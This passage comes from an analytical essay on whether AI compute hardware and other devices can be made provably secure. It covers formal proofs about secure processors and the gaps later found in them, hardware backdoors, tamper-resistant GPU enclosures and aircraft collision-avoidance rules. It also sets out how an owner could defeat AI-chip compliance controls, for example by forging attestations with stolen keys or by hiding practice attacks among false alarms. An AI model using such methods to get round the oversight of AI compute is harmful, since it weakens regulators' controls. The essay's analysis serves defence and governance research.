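A failed attempt would then reveal only that it had failed. "Everything" is a difficult requirement because the two locks contain metal parts in different positions, so they probably differ slightly in weight distribution, sound and friction. A designer could realistically prove only that the differences were too small for a specified set of instruments to detect.

### The wager on an unpickable lock

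Hatfield-Dodds, who described formal verification as overrated, saw the lock as a small test of the whole approach. In 2024 he bet Goldhaber that nobody would produce a provably unpickable lock. He staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000, so the bet made financial sense for him only if he put his chance of winning above about 91%. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he thought such projects should happen but was not predicting that they would.

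The two agreed these conditions:

- By the end of 2026, someone must have formally verified a design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically.
- At least three consistent copies must exist by then.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that keep the lock secure.
- People trying to pick the lock must be able to study the design beforehand.
- If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.

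If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity. They agreed that an arbiter from the team that runs the forum LessWrong would settle disputes. Another participant wanted them to define "picking" first, but someone else replied that finding a good definition was a large part of the task.

The definition of picking could decide the result. At ten seconds per attempt, someone with a full set of a thousand keys could try them all in under three hours. The lock would open for the correct key, as its specification required, and the arbiter would have to decide whether that was picking. A designer could avoid the question by making a lock with many more possible keys.

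As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have announced a verified lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win at the first deadline. This supports his prediction, which allowed for nobody trying, but it is much weaker evidence that such a lock is impossible.

### The "unpickable" lock of 2026

Works By Design, an engineering channel on YouTube, built a new lock in 2026, though without a formal proof. Hackaday's *Making The Most Pick-Proof Lock Yet* (2026) describes how it works. The user inserts a key and turns a detachable handle, and gears carry the key away from the keyhole to the pins. No straight path connects the keyhole to the pins. The lock also has a mechanism to stop bumping, an attack in which a sharp knock briefly frees the pins. A locksmith who had seen the computer model could not open an early metal version.

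A member of Lock Pickers United, a community of enthusiasts, suggested that the lock might be opened by impressioning, which means gradually shaping a blank key using the marks the lock leaves on it. The maker used a plastic pin to make this harder. But about two weeks later, Hackaday reported that a picker known as Lock Noob had opened the lock this way in a little over an hour, and that the plastic pin had given him little trouble. TechEBlog's *Picking Works by Design Unpickable NPX Lock* puts the time at two hours and adds that he had taken the lock apart beforehand.

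By the end, Lock Noob had in effect made a correct key. The lock may never have opened for a wrong key, so a proof that it followed the rule about heights could have been valid. But it broke the rule about information, because he could use the marks it left to improve each attempt.

(*The Unpickable Lock*, an article by Vedhathiri (2026), credits this lock to Shane Wighton, but that seems to be a mistake. Wighton runs another channel, Stuff Made Here, which had produced its own "unpickable" lock several years earlier. Both Hackaday and Freezenet's *Another YouTuber Steps Forward With Lock for LockPickingLawyer* treat the two makers as different people.)

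A Hackaday reader recalls that one version of Wighton's lock measured the key, transferred the measurements to a second set of pins and compared those pins with the secret combination. This is close to Omohundro's remedy of separating sensing from checking. LockPickingLawyer, a well-known lock expert, praised the originality of Wighton's work but still found several easy ways to defeat it. The separation is therefore not enough if the design can be defeated in other ways.

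An earlier Works By Design lock shows why the wager requires a published design. In Freezenet's *Works By Design ‘Unpickable’ Lock Picked By Georgia Jim*, the picker says he studied detailed drawings for four and a half to five hours before opening the lock in thirteen minutes. He thought working out the mechanism without them would probably have taken a month. A lock that depends on secret drawings might stop most burglars, but it would not be secure in the way Tegmark and Omohundro want.

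### What researchers have proved about processors

Processors are in some ways easier to model than locks. Designers describe them in precise languages, and most of their behaviour consists of exact changes to stored bits. Designers can also list what one program can observe about another, such as values in shared memory and the number of clock cycles an operation takes.

seL4, the operating-system kernel that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, has one of the best-known proofs. It shows that the kernel's code follows its specification, and further proofs show that the kernel can keep programs' data separate. The developers openly list what they assume. The processor has to work as its manual describes, and the code that starts the machine has to be correct. Some components can read or write memory without going through the processor, which engineers call direct memory access (DMA). The system's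 designers have to disable them or make sure they behave. The proofs about separation also leave out leaks through timing.

Other projects have extended proofs into the hardware. VRASED adds remote attestation to cheap microcontrollers. Its designers verified the added hardware, the trusted software and how the two work together. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) compares it with Sancus, another security design for small processors. Sancus needed 12 times as many look-up tables (basic building blocks of a reprogrammable chip) and 22 times as many registers, but it finished an attestation in 1.3 million clock cycles, compared with 3.6 million for VRASED. Much of the difference is probably because Sancus does the whole job in hardware, but VRASED shows that a verified design doesn't have to be large.

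Capability machines are a more general approach. To reach memory on these processors, a program needs a capability rather than just an address. A capability is an unforgeable token that specifies which stretch of memory the program may use and how. For Morello, an experimental processor from Arm, researchers proved that a program cannot use its capabilities to gain more access than they already allow. If a program's capability covered only a buffer, the hardware would then stop the program from writing past the buffer's end. The proof concerns the architecture, an exact description of what each instruction should do, so the circuits that carry out the instructions need separate verification.

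### Interrupts and the proof about Sancus

Sancus lets a trusted program run in an enclave, a protected region of memory that other software on the device should not be able to read. But an attacker could still learn secrets from a side channel, such as the time an operation takes.

An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current program and deal with something else. The processor normally finishes its current instruction first, so the delay before it responds depends on how many cycles that instruction still needs. An attacker who interrupts an enclave and measures this delay can learn something about what the enclave is doing. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) gives an example in which these delays revealed which keys a user had pressed.

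In 2020, Matteo Busi, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published a fix for Sancus that adds waiting time so that the total delay is always the same. They also proved by hand that interrupts would give an attacker no new power. The proof's definitions alone filled about 35 pages.

Their theorem has much in common with the rule about information for a lock. Let T(s) be a trusted program containing a secret s, let A be an attacker who cannot use interrupts, and let A′ be one who can. Write A[T(s)] for everything attacker A observes while the program runs. A consequence of the theorem is:

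if A[T(0)] = A[T(1)], then A′[T(0)] = A′[T(1)]

If a program hides its secret from the weaker attacker, it should also hide it from the stronger one. Programmers could then check their programs against only the weaker attacker and ignore interrupts. The theorem doesn't protect a program that already leaks its secret to the weaker attacker. For example, if a program takes nine cycles when its secret is 0 and two when it is 1, both attackers can learn the secret with a clock.

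### What "Mind the Gap" found

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) examined VRASED and the version of Sancus with secure interrupts. Van Bulck and Piessens had helped to write the Sancus proof, so they had good reason to know its assumptions. The three researchers looked for behaviour that the proofs did not cover and tested attacks by simulating the hardware code cycle by cycle. They found many successful attacks, all of which violated security properties that the designers had proved.

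Their work distinguishes several kinds of problem:

- The implementation can differ from the model. For example, the Sancus model assumed that no instruction took more than six cycles, but one took seven.
- The model can leave out something the attacker is able to do, such as use a component that the model doesn't contain.
- The deduction can contain a mistake, so that the conclusion does not follow even for the model.

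The first problem shows how a tiny error can undo a proof. Suppose the processor adds waiting time so that every response to an interrupt takes six cycles. If the current instruction has two cycles left when the interrupt arrives, the processor finishes it and waits another four. If the instruction has seven cycles left, the response is a cycle late, and waiting can't make it earlier. An attacker can notice the difference and learn which instruction was running.

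A later paper lists seven mismatches from this work between Sancus and its model. One is the seven-cycle instruction. Another is that the first instruction after an interrupt took one cycle too long. Attackers could resume an interrupted enclave more than once or restart it at the wrong time. Enclaves could use outside memory and change how interrupts worked, although the model forbade both. The processor also allowed several enclaves, while the model contained only one.

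Bognar and colleagues also found a new side channel involving direct memory access (DMA). This flaw is harder to blame on careless programming, because a designer who stops a component from reading secret memory may still overlook what an attacker can learn from that component's timing.

Van Bulck later counted more than 16 mismatches or omissions in the two designs, a figure that may include some found in 2024. At least three other designs, PURE, APEX and RATA, rely on VRASED's security arguments, so the flaws could affect them too. Bognar and colleagues demonstrated an attack on an extension of VRASED in APEX, and warned that their other attacks might also work on the derived designs.

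The attacks worked in a simulation of the hardware code, so even devices built exactly to the design would have been vulnerable.

### Repairs and further mistakes

Bognar and colleagues supplied patches for the flaws in the hardware code, but called the patches ad hoc and said they could not rule out further vulnerabilities. Other researchers found more vulnerabilities two years later.

Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a tool called ALVIE that looks for mismatches automatically. It works in three stages:

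1. The user specifies what the trusted program and the attacker may do, and what the attacker can observe.
2. ALVIE runs many combinations of these actions on a simulator built from the Sancus hardware code, and uses the results to construct a simplified model of the processor's behaviour.
3. It checks whether an attacker with interrupts can distinguish two secrets that an attacker without interrupts cannot. If so, it produces an example that people can reproduce.

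ALVIE found six of the seven known mismatches in the original code and confirmed that the patches had fixed them. It could not test the seventh because the tool didn't yet support multiple enclaves. It also found two new mismatches in the patched version. In the model, a forbidden memory access or an attempt to reset the processor led to an exception, an error that other software could handle. The real design restarted instead. An attacker could use interrupts to learn when the restart happened, and so work out which way the program had gone at a decision that depended on a secret.

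Each test took between an hour and a couple of days on a server, so developers could repeat the analysis whenever they changed the design. But the check is statistical, because ALVIE tries only a sample of possible attacks. With the researchers' settings, there is at least a 0.99^4 ≈ 96% chance that all four models it compares are sufficiently accurate. If they are, the comparison also has at least a 96% chance of being correct.

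These percentages concern actions that the tool selects at random. The tool could easily miss a flaw that appears in one random sequence out of a million, and an attacker would not choose sequences at random. ALVIE is therefore a good way to find mistakes, but a clean result gives limited assurance against a determined attacker.

In *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, Busi, Degano and colleagues then reported an error in the model itself. Five of the seven researchers had worked on the original proof. By combining an interrupt with a forbidden memory access, an attacker could distinguish two programs that the theorem treated as indistinguishable. The obvious repair for the two new mismatches was to make the processor handle exceptions as the model did, but even a processor that matched the model exactly would have had this leak.

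Their correction makes the processor respond to a forbidden access a fixed time after the instruction starts. In their example the secret still leaks, but the leak is now visible to an attacker without interrupts too, so a programmer checking against that simpler attacker would notice it. The theorem can hold again because the leaky program no longer passes that check, though someone still has to fix the program.

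The original theorem was false, so a sound proof checker would not have accepted any proof of it. The researchers therefore recommend machine-checked proofs. These would catch mistakes in deduction, but a proof about an inaccurate model could still pass the check.

Engineers can also write the processor in a language designed for proofs, such as the research languages Kôika and Kami, and generate the hardware code from it. If the translation is also verified, the code should match the model. *Bridging the Gap* points out that this doesn't help with processors already written in ordinary hardware languages. It also doesn't reveal attacks that the designers forgot to include.

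The processor underneath Sancus is a small 16-bit design with no cache and predictable timing, which made it about as easy a subject for a proof as the researchers could have chosen. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, many calculations running at once and several kinds of shared memory. A first proof about its security would probably contain at least as many mistakes as the Sancus proof did.

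### A chip that differs from its design

In the Sancus and VRASED cases, someone could find the problem by studying the design, but that won't reveal something the factory adds to the chip. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a backdoor of this kind, called A2. A2 is the hidden capacitor that Tegmark and Omohundro mention in their list of unsolved problems.

The researchers added a very small analogue circuit to the layout of an open-source processor and tested it in real chips. Once the circuit builds up enough charge, it changes a stored bit, which gives an ordinary program the processor's highest privileges. In ordinary use, the charge leaks away and the chip behaves normally. The researchers ran a range of standard test programs, and none set off the backdoor.

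The owner of such a chip could have a correct specification, correct hardware code and a valid proof connecting the two, yet the proof would still not describe the chip. The model gap here includes both the extra circuit and the kind of physics that makes it work. Digital models represent signals as zeros and ones, so they cannot represent a charge that builds up gradually.

The buyer needs evidence about manufacturing, which another proof of the design would not provide. That evidence might come from inspections inside the factory or detailed images of finished chips. Some imaging methods destroy the chip, so an inspector who uses them can examine only a sample, not the chips that customers will use. If the factory had altered 1% of a very large batch, a random sample of 100 chips would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no altered ones, so even an inspector with perfect images could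 miss the alteration.

A proof about the factory, which Tegmark and Omohundro hope for, would also apply only to a model of it, and a factory is a much more complicated physical system than a chip. Independent factories and inspectors could reduce the risk without such a proof, because an attacker would have to compromise several of them.

### What a proof adds

A proof is still valuable when some of its assumptions are uncertain. If a valid proof shows that a device follows its rule whenever all the assumptions hold, then:

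probability of breaking the rule ≤ probability that at least one assumption is false

Suppose a proof relies on 20 assumptions and the designers are justified in being 99% confident of each. The chance that at least one is false is at most 20 × 1% = 20%, so the device has at least an 80% chance of obeying the rule. If better tests raise the confidence in each assumption to 99.9%, the chance that at least one is false falls to at most 2%. These limits hold however clever the attacker is, because an attacker may well find a false assumption but can't make the device break the rule if all 20 are true.

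Justifying that confidence is the hard part. The Sancus designers presumably felt sure they knew how long the slowest instruction took. The calculation omits any assumption that nobody thought to write down, unless the designers add an allowance for it.

Writing a proof can also expose vulnerabilities that testing would miss, as it did with libcrux. Testers can then use the finished proof to decide where to look. Bognar and colleagues knew that an instruction longer than six cycles would undermine the Sancus proof, so they didn't have to test everything equally. ALVIE used the theorem itself as its test. This kind of testing is more useful than running ordinary programs on the processor and waiting for a failure.

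A lock maker could combine proof with measurement. Engineers might prove that a design reveals nothing to a specified set of instruments as long as every gap between its parts is below 0.02 mm. The factory would then measure each lock and reject any with a gap of that size or larger. The proof would cover every permitted shape, and the measurements would show that a particular lock had one of those shapes when it left the factory. The maker would also have to test the proof's model of friction and contact, and allow for wear and for what an owner might do to the lock later.

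This approach could plausibly produce a lock that is much harder to pick than any on sale today, and it is disappointing that nobody has seriously tried. It is harder to apply to an AI chip. A factory can measure every important gap in a lock, but nobody can measure every transistor and connection in a chip of that size, so a buyer who relies on a proof about the chip also has to trust the people who made it.

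## Can a device resist the person who owns it?

A chip can match its proof perfectly when it leaves the factory and then go to an owner who wants to break its rule. Such a chip is harder to protect than a bank's server. The bank wants its server to stay secure and keeps it in a locked building, so a thief has to get past the guards and finish before anyone notices. The owner of a GPU employs any guards in the building, can control the chip's power supply and network connection, and can work on it in private for months.

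The owner can also buy spare devices to practise on. If a GPU costs $30,000 and every failed attempt to open one destroys it, 100 failures would cost $3 million. That is only 0.1% of the price of the GPUs in a data centre with 100,000 of them.

How much effort an owner can put into an attack depends partly on whether it must stay secret. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats secretly to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it. But they mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part. They think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the task in secret, or thousands if it had decided to break a treaty openly.

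### Noticing an intruder

One common defence is a conductive mesh, a fine pattern of wire or metal embedded in the enclosure's walls. The device constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, and a sudden change suggests that someone has drilled or cut through it.

Sensors inside the casing can detect other signs of tampering. Light suggests that someone has opened the casing, and an unusual temperature or voltage may mean that someone is trying to make the circuits malfunction. Petrie and Aarne would also measure radiation and how fast the temperature changes. Another method measures how radio waves travel inside the casing, but researchers have tested the prototype only with metal probes.

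A battery keeps the sensors running when the device has no outside power, such as during shipping. The designer has to decide whether the device should erase its keys when the battery runs down. If it does, a forgotten crate of GPUs becomes useless, but if it doesn't, an attacker can disable the sensors by waiting for the battery to die.

The casing also has to let out an AI chip's heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path into the casing, or keeping the cooling liquid in a sealed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

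### Keys that depend on the casing

A device can also derive its secret key from its enclosure, using what engineers call a physically unclonable function. Each enclosure's mesh has slightly different electrical properties, which the device measures and uses to calculate the key. If someone damages the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the right key. This works without a battery, because there is no stored key to protect while the power is off.

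But calculating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, so an attacker might try to read it there.

A chip that loses its key may still be able to compute. The manufacturer could prevent this by encrypting something the chip needs, such as its firmware, with the key from the casing. But if every chip uses the same firmware, an owner needs only one unencrypted copy to get all the tampered chips working again. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

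### Erasing keys and destroying chips

Zeroisation protects information by erasing it. A thief who opens a bank's security device finds nothing to steal. A GPU whose keys have been erased can no longer sign false statements about what it has done, but its arithmetic circuits still work.

For this reason, a device that enforces a rule also needs a way to disable its processor. Petrie and Aarne describe three:

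- Capacitors can send a damaging voltage through the chip. Manufacturers could add them to existing designs fairly easily.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A chip could contain millions of them and work only while they were in the right pattern, but its designers would have to build them in from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

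### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the American standard for cryptographic modules, which can be devices or programs. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and the American and Canadian governments jointly issue the certificate. The standard has four levels, and for a hardware module the physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
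| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque casing, with seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering, or locks that resist picking |
| 3 | A strong casing that erases unprotected keys if someone opens a cover, plus protection or testing against unusual temperatures and voltages |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, followed by immediate erasure, with active protection against unusual temperatures and voltages and against deliberately caused faults |

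Even a level 4 certificate covers only a particular version of the module, within a boundary that the manufacturer defines. It doesn't certify that the module is unbreakable, and it includes no estimate of how much a successful attack would cost. According to the standard, a module can meet the requirements without being secure.

A module can also meet the certificate's requirements by erasing its keys while the rest of the machine keeps running, whereas a compliant GPU would have to stop running.

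The four level 4 products that Petrie and Aarne found come from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but neither company publishes much about its defences. Secrecy is common in this field, because physical defences tend to be weaker than cryptographic ones. Such secrecy is a problem for flexHEGs, whose designers want to publish everything so that rival governments can check for back doors.

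An older IBM device, the 4758, shows why it matters what a certificate covers. Its hardware had reached the top level of an earlier version of the standard, but in 2001 researchers at Cambridge extracted a key through a flaw in the banking software that ran on it, without breaking through the casing.

### The attacks on confidential computing

There is much better evidence about the processors that companies already use for confidential computing. These processors encrypt a program's data in memory, so the program can run on someone else's computer without the operator reading the data. They also produce attestations, which let a customer check what is running. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, people have used such systems to train proprietary AI models, protect encrypted chats and process cryptocurrency transactions. Tegmark and Omohundro list one such system, Intel's SGX, as an example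 of existing secure hardware.

Researchers knew well before 2025 that physical access could undermine this protection. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker with physical access could learn which parts of memory a protected program was using. In 2024, an attack called BadRAM defeated AMD's protections with equipment that SecurityWeek priced at $10. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes.

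Three further attacks followed in the autumn of 2025. All of them require physical access to the server's memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Protected data |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's GPU protections | Attestation keys |

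Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. One of them, Jo Van Bulck, had helped find the gaps in the proof about Sancus. The researchers say that the attack leaves no trace and that manufacturers can't easily fix the problem because it lies in the hardware's design. A maintenance worker would have enough access to carry out the attack.

The attestation keys were probably the more serious loss. With a key from WireTap, an attacker could pass off an exposed machine as genuine SGX hardware, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, then extended the work to newer processors. They took keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). They also showed that someone with these keys could run AI programs without the protections Nvidia's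 confidential computing was supposed to provide.

This is close to the worst case for a regulator, because an owner could run forbidden software on an unprotected machine and send a statement, signed with a genuine key, that the machine was running something else.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which might be difficult for a visiting technician to get, but the owner normally has it already.

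### "Out of scope"

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel replied to the first two studies that its memory encryption gave only limited protection against physical attacks, as it had said in 2021. It did not plan to list the problem in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, but it recommended a feature of its newer processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail followed four weeks later and affected the same generations of processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fixes. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia had not claimed that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

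Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) agrees that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Both points have merit. The technical documents stated the exclusion, but a customer who had heard that the system protected data "even from the cloud provider" could reasonably expect protection from the provider's own staff.

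The exclusion is decisive for a compliant GPU, because the owner always has physical access. Intel suggests that customers find out who controls a machine and how well that party protects it. This may help a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the company.

The attacks don't show that a secure enclosure would fail. The researchers could reach the connection between the processor and its memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting all the chip's memory inside the tamper-proof casing, so an attacker would have to get through the casing first. Nobody has yet built such a casing for an AI chip and let outside experts attack it, so there is no comparable evidence about how well it would work.

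### Could anyone prove that a device detects every attack?

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that is provably safe against specified levels of attack. They also want proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, which is a far more demanding goal.

An inequality expresses the stronger demand. For an attack a, let d(a) be the time until a sensor detects it, r the time the device takes to respond, and b(a) the time until the attack succeeds. The device is safe if, for every attack a:

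d(a) + r < b(a)

If even one successful attack never disturbs a sensor, d(a) is infinite for that attack and the inequality fails. If "every attack" means every attack on a list that engineers have drawn up, they can test each one and measure the times, but a proof about every attack that physics allows also has to cover those nobody has thought of.

A device can sometimes resist its owner. Suppose it is covered by a flat mesh of parallel conducting lines, each 0.1 mm wide, with 0.2 mm gaps between them. Any round hole at least 0.4 mm across must completely cut at least one line, because 0.4 mm is the width of one gap plus the lines on both sides. The proof holds for any tool, including one not yet invented, but it assumes that the factory placed the lines accurately and that the device detects a broken one.

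But the proof doesn't cover thinner holes or attacks that leave the casing intact, such as measuring the chip's power use from outside. The designers would need a similar argument for every way matter, energy or information can cross the casing. They can't block them all, since a working GPU has to take in electricity and data and send out results and heat.

It seems possible to prove that parts of an enclosure resist specified attacks. Proving that an AI chip resists all possible attacks does not seem feasible yet, because no one knows how to write down everything that physics would allow an attacker to do to it.

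### False alarms and deliberate alarms

Sensitive sensors also react to harmless events. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among their design goals but don't say how rare they should be. If each chip had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the annual cost would be $30 million.

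This would interrupt training only slightly more often. A 54-day job on 16,000 chips, like Meta's training of Llama 3, would have about 24 stops on top of the 466 that Meta recorded. Most of the cost would come from replacing the chips.

False alarms would also help an owner cheat. If an owner ruined 100 chips while practising, an inspector would see 1,100 destroyed chips instead of about 1,000, and might blame the difference on a bad batch. The inspector would have to examine the chips to find out what had happened.

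Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose three sensors each have an independent 1% chance of reacting to a power surge. If any one of them can trigger the response, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If two must agree, it falls to about 0.03%. Real sensors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since the same surge may affect them all. Requiring two to agree also means an attacker has to fool only two sensors instead of all three. Petrie and Aarne prefer to let each sensor trigger the response alone.

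Attackers could also set off the alarms on purpose. This adds little danger if they have to reach each chip, because someone standing next to a GPU could smash it anyway. The danger is much greater if a single event can set off the alarms in thousands of devices. A cooling failure that would otherwise stop a data centre for a day might then destroy every chip in it.

A staged response would limit the damage from a false alarm. The device could warn other devices first, then stop work and erase its keys, and destroy the processor only if it detected a clear breach of the casing. An inspector could load new keys but could not restore a destroyed processor. Each extra stage takes time, though, which a fast attacker might use to disable the final response.

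Some equipment should never destroy itself, whatever its sensors detect. An aircraft in flight still needs its controls after someone has tampered with them.

### Surviving the loss of some devices

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, so they rely on the network to remain secure without the destroyed device.

One way to build such a network is to require several devices to approve a dangerous action. Suppose a laboratory's DNA synthesiser needs approval from seven devices out of ten, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each one. The chance of compromising at least seven is then about one in 110,000. The laboratory can also lose three devices and still use the synthesiser.

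The calculation depends heavily on the devices being independent of one another. If the ten devices have the same design, someone who learns to break one can probably break the others. If they are all in the same building, one owner can attack them all. The network therefore needs devices from different manufacturers, in places that different people control.

A network of GPUs has a further problem, because an unlocked GPU can do useful work alone. The other chips can't make it follow the rule, but they can withhold encryption keys to keep it out of their training jobs. The unlocked chip must first be detected, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any chip that misses one.

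A compromised chip can undermine communication between other chips until they exclude it. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose, each chip encrypts its messages with a single key that it shares with all the recipients. An attacker who compromises one recipient can therefore read the sender's messages to the others or forge new ones. Occasional signatures with the sender's private key would expose the forgeries, but they wouldn't keep the messages secret.

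### The cost of unlocking each chip

Petrie's off-switches rely on the other answer to the owner's advantages. If a forbidden training job needs thousands of chips, the defence only has to make each one expensive enough to unlock. Petrie and Aarne say the cost at scale depends on how often an attack works, how long it takes, what it costs each time and how easily the attacker can get the equipment.

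Suppose each attempt costs an amount A, succeeds with probability p and otherwise destroys a chip worth V. The average cost of each unlocked chip is:

(A + (1 − p)V) / p

Let A be $5,000 and V be $30,000. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each unlocked chip costs $320,000, and 10,000 of them cost $3.2 billion. If practice raises the success rate to 90%, the cost falls to about $8,900 a chip, or $89 million for 10,000. The attacker also pays once for the practice.

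Petrie's threat model is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which works out at $100,000 a chip. Using the same figures and leaving out the cost of practice, the enclosure would meet that standard only if attackers failed at least 73% of the time. Testers could estimate the failure rate by attacking a few hundred devices, but a well-funded owner might practise for longer than the testers did.

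This way of measuring security works for attacks that someone has to repeat by hand on each chip, but a software flaw, once found, can unlock every chip for almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the device to be secure against attacks that don't involve opening it, but only resistant to physical intrusion.

TEE.fail falls between the two. It requires physical access, but the attacker can keep using the stolen key afterwards. If a regulator accepts any number of attestations signed with that key, one successful attack could let thousands of unprotected machines pass as protected. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to give every chip its own key, and the regulator would have to keep a list of the chips and notice when two machines used the same key. An owner who wanted to disguise 10,000 machines would then have to repeat the attack 10,000 times to get a key for each.

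## Can the rule be written correctly? Aircraft that refuse commands

A device will enforce a badly written rule even if nobody can open it or feed it false data. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a plane that refuses to fly into buildings seems like one of their easier cases, because "flying into a building" is much easier to define than "harm". Engineers have spent decades building aircraft that resist their pilots' commands, so there is good evidence about how such rules work and fail.

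### A keep-out rule for an aircraft

The obvious formal rule is that the aircraft must never enter a forbidden region F, which could contain every building and a margin around it. A device that enforces this rule has to act while the aircraft can still avoid F. An airliner flying towards F from ten metres away has not yet broken the rule, but by then nothing can prevent it from doing so.

The designer therefore needs a model of how the aircraft moves and a list M of escape manoeuvres, such as a hard turn to the left or right. A state s consists of the aircraft's position, speed, heading and angle of bank. It is safe if at least one escape manoeuvre would keep the aircraft out of F from then on:

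s is safe if there is a manoeuvre m in M such that, for every time t ≥ 0, position(s, m, t) is outside F

Suppose the device checks the controls ten times a second. It lets a command through only if the aircraft will stay outside F until the next check and will still be in a safe state at that point. Otherwise it flies the escape manoeuvre. An aircraft that starts in a safe state can never enter F, because every permitted command leaves an escape available and the device uses that escape while it still works. The proof is short and doesn't depend on who is at the controls or what they want.

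How early the device must act depends on how tightly the aircraft can turn. An aircraft flying level at speed v and banked at an angle φ follows a circle of radius:

r = v² / (g tan φ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 130 m/s (about 470 km/h), the radius is about 3.0 km at 30° of bank and 1.0 km at 60°. An aircraft heading straight for a long row of towers gets one radius closer to them before it is flying parallel to the row. The device would have to take over at least 23 seconds before impact at 30° of bank, but could wait until less than 8 seconds before at 60°.

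A single tower is easier to avoid. If the forbidden region is a circle of radius R and the aircraft is heading for its centre, it can still turn away if it is at least √(R² + 2Rr) from the centre, where r is its turning radius. For R = 500 m, that distance is about 1.8 km at 30° of bank and 1.1 km at 60°.

The steeper turn lets the device wait longer before it intervenes. But in a level turn at 60° everyone on board feels twice their normal weight, and the speed below which the aircraft stalls rises by 41%. The proof works equally well whether the device intervenes early and often or late and violently, so the designer has to choose between them.

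### Position, wind and maps

The formula describes an aircraft that is already banked. If the aircraft takes six seconds to roll to 60°, it travels up to 780 m closer to the towers in that time. Speed matters even more, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft flying 10% faster than the device's estimate needs a circle 21% wider.

The circle is also measured relative to the air. A wind of 25 m/s blowing towards the towers would carry the aircraft 300 m closer during the 12 seconds it takes to turn parallel to them at 60° of bank. At 30° the turn takes 36 seconds, and the wind would carry it 900 m. Every lap would end nearer the towers, so circling would no longer be a safe escape, and the aircraft would have to finish the manoeuvre by flying away.

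The device also needs to know where the aircraft is. If an attacker sends false satellite signals that shift the calculated position by a kilometre, the error can use up the whole margin for the steep turn. (A chip that has to work out its own location faces a similar problem.) The aircraft also loses its margin around a new tower or crane that is missing from the map, while a building mapped in the wrong place could stop it from reaching a runway.

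Even the words "for every time t" are a problem, because no aircraft can fly forever. A better rule would require an escape that ends at a runway the aircraft can reach. But if both engines fail over a city, there may be no runway within reach. A rule that only separates safe states from unsafe ones doesn't help the pilot or the device choose the least bad place to come down.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

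Fighter jets already use something close to the keep-out rule, with the ground as the forbidden region. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if a crash is imminent, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery before he woke up.

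Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The US Navy now plans to install it on two types of jet, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports. Most of these figures come from organisations that built or bought the system, but when a pilot passes out and wakes up in a climbing aircraft, that is strong evidence that it works. Engineers spent nearly three decades researching and testing it.

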